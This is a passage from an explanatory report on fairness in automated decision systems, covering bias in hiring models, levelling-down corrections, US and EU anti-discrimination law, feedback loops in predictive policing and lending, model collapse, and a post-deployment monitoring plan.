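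The direction of the gap depends on the model and the question. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries, and all five estimated 1% to 3% more for the male version of a CV. Part of that gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which the researchers had varied along with the names. An employer should therefore test every kind of output it uses, with its real prompts.

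Equal outputs don't show that a model has stopped using stereotypes internally. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that a user's race or gender could shift three open models' internal measure of expertise while barely affecting the complexity of their answers. Artificially raising that measure increased one model's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, so a shift could matter in another task. Edits can also change behaviour without removing the information behind it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) found that after a common edit that pushes a model towards the other gender, the original gender could be recovered in 99% of cases, up from 78%. Karvonen and Marks used a different edit, but theirs also needs retesting whenever the task changes.

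### Levelling down and minimum standards

A correction can close a gap between groups without helping anyone. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods do this in practice, because they limit the difference between two groups, and making the better-off group worse off also reduces that difference.

| | Found in A | Found in B | Missed in total |
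|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Equalised by levelling down | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| At least 85% in each group | 90 | 85 | 25 |

The second model satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, but 20 more people have an undetected cancer. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards instead. The developer requires a detection rate of at least 85% in every group and is not allowed to worsen results for A to meet it. To reach 85% in B, the developer may have to lower the threshold for that group, which causes more false alarms, or pay for better data.

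A minimum standard leaves a gap of 5 points in this example, and someone has to justify the figure of 85%. It also suits some decisions better than others. Detecting one patient's cancer takes nothing from another patient, but an employer with 75 interview slots can offer more to group B only by offering fewer to group A. This moves interviews between groups without reducing the total, so the employer has to justify the new division. An auditor can detect levelling down by reporting each group's results before and after a correction, as well as the gap between them.

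### May a correction use group membership?

American law restricts the use of race or sex to correct a gap between groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Group-specific cut-offs in hiring are therefore very risky, at least if a court treats the model's score as a test result. The Act protects people of every race and sex, so an employer could also be liable for a language model that favours Black or female applicants.

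Reweighing is easier to defend, because the developer uses group membership only during training, and the finished model gives the same score to any two people with the same features. But the developer still chose the weights by race or sex, and it is unclear how courts would treat that. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had passed. The Court held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact before it takes such a step, but that it may consider how to make a test fair to all races while designing it. This favours corrections made before anyone applies, especially if they treat everyone alike, such as using a better label or removing an irrelevant feature. The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement makes it harder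 to cite that liability to justify corrections that go further.

European law allows some positive action but limits automatic preferences. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a rule giving women priority over equally qualified men, provided that an individual assessment could still favour a man. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule giving priority to less qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex. A lower threshold for one group resembles the rule in *Abrahamsson* if the scores are accurate. If the scores underrate that group, the employer can argue that the lower threshold corrects a measurement error, but will need evidence of it.

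Article 4a of the AI Act permits organisations to process sensitive data to correct bias, but a decision based on the correction must still comply with discrimination law. The article's deletion rule also suits reweighting better than group-specific thresholds. A developer can reweight the training data, retrain the model and then delete the group labels, whereas applying a group-specific threshold requires knowing every new applicant's group for as long as the system is in use.

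## Watching for feedback after deployment

An audit usually treats the data as fixed, but once a system is in use, its decisions affect what the organisation records next. A developer who retrains on those records is training partly on the system's own past choices. Unlike the exaggeration within one training run, the effect of this feedback loop builds up over repeated rounds of use and retraining, so a system can pass its audit and become unfair later.

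### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records happen to show 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, where it records one more incident. Nobody records crime in the other district. After 30 days the records show 41 incidents and 10, and after a year 376 and 10. The gap grows without limit even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

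Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled predictive policing with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded incidents in districts A and B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find crime, which happens with probability λ_A or λ_B depending on the district, they add another ball of the same colour. Real police forces spread their patrols more widely than in this model.

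If the crime rates are equal, A's share of the balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting numbers. With 11 red balls and 10 black ones, it has a 95% chance of settling between 32% and 73%, and further patrols will not bring it back to 50%.

Unequal crime rates give a more extreme result. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn, the chance that the next new ball is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

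Suppose police divide patrols between areas A and B in proportion to each area's recorded crime, and find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols start evenly split, B supplies 52.4% of new records. This raises B's share of patrols, which raises its share of new records again, until B gets every patrol.

Ensign and colleagues' correction discounts incidents that police found because the system sent them to a particular district. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, the police discard 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Over 1,000 days with a 10% crime rate in both districts, patrols would find about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B, and the police would keep 9 from each.

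Residents also report crimes, regardless of where police patrol. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, one of two neighbourhoods had 57% of their combined estimated drug crime. Under the uncorrected urn model, it eventually received every patrol when the model used only incidents that police discovered. With reported incidents weighted equally, it would receive about 60% of patrols, according to the researchers' formula. The correction brought its share close to 57% in both cases. The correction assumes that reports and discoveries reflect true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail if they don't.

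### The Oakland simulation and its critics

The Oakland data came from a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They estimated where drug users lived by combining census data with a national health survey, then compared the result with police records. Some neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas, and had higher proportions of non-white and low-income residents, according to the American Mathematical Society. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, according to The Markup (2021). When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, the algorithm increasingly selected the same places.

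Critics raised three objections, which Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group:

- **PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests.** Lum replied that the study's data also included reports that led to no arrest, and that reporting varies between neighbourhoods too.
- **People do not always use drugs at home.** She cited research that most drug use happens indoors, and noted that about 65% of the incidents involved possession instead of dealing. She added that the loop would arise even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.
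- **PredPol does not predict drug crime.** The company told Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it avoids drug data because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answered that the researchers chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison.

The last objection limits what the study shows about PredPol as police used it. The Markup also notes that the study included none of the predictions PredPol had issued. The simulation is better evidence of what happens when any program learns from unevenly collected records.

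### Rejected applicants and selective labels

Lenders have a similar gap in their data, because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels. A lender that overestimates a group's ability to repay will discover its error when borrowers default, but one that underestimates it will reject the group's members and get no evidence that it was wrong, so its mistake will last longer.

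The default rate among approved applicants can differ greatly from what it would be among all applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to the American lending platform LendingClub in 2012. The platform issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) defaulted, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. If it had approved every application, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%, depending on how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

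*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending algorithm is for all applicants. This problem affects error rates but not selection rates, which require no outcome data, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out.

| Remedy | What the lender learns | Who bears the cost |
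|---|---|---|
| Approve a small random share of applicants the model would reject | Real outcomes for a fair sample of them | The lender, and borrowers who default |
| Obtain outside data, such as repayments to other lenders | Outcomes for those who borrowed elsewhere | Applicants, who lose some privacy |
| Predict the missing outcomes with a second model | An estimate for everyone | Rejected applicants, if the second model repeats old mistakes |
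| Calculate bounds | The range of results the data allow | Rejected applicants, if a wide range delays a correction |

Random approval gives the most reliable evidence. If a lender approves 500 randomly chosen applicants and 30% default, the margin of error on that rate is about 4 percentage points. But 150 people will have debts they cannot repay, so the lender should keep these loans small and absorb much of the loss. A court could test its predictions by releasing a few more defendants, but it could not justify detaining people at random.

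Calculating bounds on error rates exposes nobody to new risks, and it can sometimes show that the rates differ between groups. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 630 repay, and 400 of 1,000 from group B, of whom 360 repay. Even if all 300 rejected members of A would have repaid, A's false negative rate is at most 300 / 930, or 32%. If outside evidence suggests that at least half of the 600 rejected members of B would have repaid, B's rate is at least 300 / 660, or 45%. The lender is therefore rejecting a larger share of good borrowers in B than in A, although it can't tell exactly how much larger.

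### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

Approving more people does not always help them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, simulated lending with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

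which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a p of 80%. Left to maximise profit, it therefore makes only loans that are expected to raise the borrower's score.

Demographic parity can push the bank below that level. Suppose it makes 100 loans to members of a group who each have an 80% chance of repaying, and together they gain 3,000 points. To match another group's approval rate, it makes 100 more loans to members with a 50% chance. These borrowers lose 3,750 points, so the group ends up worse off on average.

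In the simulation, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity did not. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and neither criterion lowered the average.

The simulation covers one round of lending and treats rejection as harmless. *FairSense* (2025) points out that rejected people may apply elsewhere, and that each credit check can lower their scores. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness criteria are less likely to cause harm if the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays. Selective labels can preserve this underestimate, so the result is a reason to track borrowers' outcomes after approval, not a general argument against equal lending rates.

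### Users who leave

People can also disappear from the data by choice. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service whose users are more likely to quit if it works badly for them:

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users.

Suppose each group gains 1,000 new users each round, and the share who quit equals the group's error rate. If the error rate stays constant at e, the group settles at 1,000 / e users, which is 10,000 users at a 10% error rate and 5,000 at 20%. A model retrained on this data will fit the larger group more closely, which may cause more of the smaller group to quit.

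In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Random variation gave one a small lead, and in most runs the other group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues prevented this by giving more weight in training to examples with large errors, which kept accuracy at about 80%. Their method does not require data on group membership.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their method on text prediction. Crowd workers retyped tweets in African American English or Standard American English, using models trained on different mixtures of the two, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 people's answers to simulate what would happen over time. In the simulation, their method raised the share of African American English users who would stay from 70% to 85%, with a slight fall for the other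 group. However, the workers were assigned a dialect, and the study did not observe real users leaving. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups known to face discrimination.

### Models trained on model output

Generative models create a feedback loop when developers train new models on text or images generated by older ones. Rare cases tend to disappear first, and after enough rounds the output may bear little relation to the original data, an effect called model collapse.

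Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained successive image generators, each on the previous one's output. With celebrity photos, the gender group they treated as minoritised eventually fell to 0% of the generated faces. With a second set of faces, the images deteriorated but the groups stayed balanced, so the loss of a group is not inevitable. Using equal amounts of real and synthetic data greatly slowed the collapse. Choosing training batches with more equal numbers from each group also reduced unfairness in many of the tests.

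Language models can show similar effects. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it had written. When the model wrote them by completing the openings of real biographies, an index of the gap between how often it recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. They argue that fairness declines before ordinary measures of quality do. The first round supports this, since the index rose to 15.8 while the score on a general knowledge test barely changed, but by the fifth round that score had fallen from 42% to 32%. When the model instead wrote biographies from a few examples, the index rose to 18.8 and then returned almost to its starting level.

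*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical models trained only on earlier models' output increasingly described middle-aged men. By the fourth generation, a sample of their radiology reports contained no mentions of masses, nodules or fractures. Producing more synthetic data did not help, but mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much of the variety.

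How much real data is enough depends on the setting. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models kept their performance with 10% to 20% synthetic data over one to three rounds, and that larger shares degraded it. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a simple statistical model that keeps all its past data and can't tell real from synthetic. It avoids collapse if the sum

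Σ (real share of the new batch × new batch's share of all data)

grows without limit over the rounds. With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the round. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, any fixed share of real data is enough. If the real share itself shrinks as 1/t, the sum stays finite and the model never recovers the true distribution. Recovery also becomes slower once more than half of each batch is synthetic.

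Neither result measures what happens to separate groups. If 10% of a batch of 100,000 records is real and a group makes up 1% of the real data, the batch contains about 100 real records from that group. A mixture that protects average performance could still have too few real records to protect performance for that group, so developers should set a minimum number for each group.

### A monitoring plan

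None of these studies followed a deployed system through a complete feedback loop. Real data confirm some links in the loop, such as the missing outcomes at LendingClub, but the long-run results come from simulations, laboratory experiments or mathematics. An organisation needs its own logs to find out whether its system is in one.

For each decision, the log should include the model version, the inputs, the score, the threshold, any change a person made and the eventual outcome. It should also record whether each new training example came from a random approval, a patrol the system directed, a resident's report or another model. If the organisation must by law delete sensitive data, it may still be able to keep monthly totals by group.

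The triggers below are illustrative starting points, not legal standards. The organisation should set its own before launch.

| Monthly comparison by group | What a change may reveal | Example trigger for a fresh audit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants or users | Badly served people are leaving | A fall of one-fifth since launch |
| Selection rates | The system has become less favourable to a group | An impact ratio below 0.8 |
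| Outcomes of random approvals | The model wrongly rejects good applicants | A gap larger than the agreed tolerance |
| Outcomes after approval | Decisions meant to help are doing harm | An average loss for any group |
| Share of training data from the system or other models | The model is learning from its own output | More than half of new records |
| Share of appeals that succeed | Errors are concentrated in one group | Twice the rate of other groups |

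An organisation should also audit the system whenever it introduces a new model version, threshold or data source, or applies the system to a new population. Monthly tests will produce some false alarms, so the organisation can use a stricter significance level or wait for a second month's result, unless the possible harm is too serious to delay a response.

The organisation also needs a fixed test set with labels collected independently of the system. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against labels produced by the one before it, accuracy appeared to be nearly 100% and the gap in error rates nearly zero, even though both were getting worse when measured against the original data.

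People affected by a decision can find errors that do not appear in the logs, but only if they know that a system was involved. The organisation should tell them, give the main reasons for the decision, and let them see and correct their data. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires American lenders to explain refusals. Someone with the authority to reverse the decision should review each appeal by a stated deadline. A successful appeal should also correct the training record, or the next model may learn the same mistake. Members of a badly treated group may still file few appeals because they lack the time, advice or trust to complain, so the organisation should also review a random sample of decisions that nobody contested.
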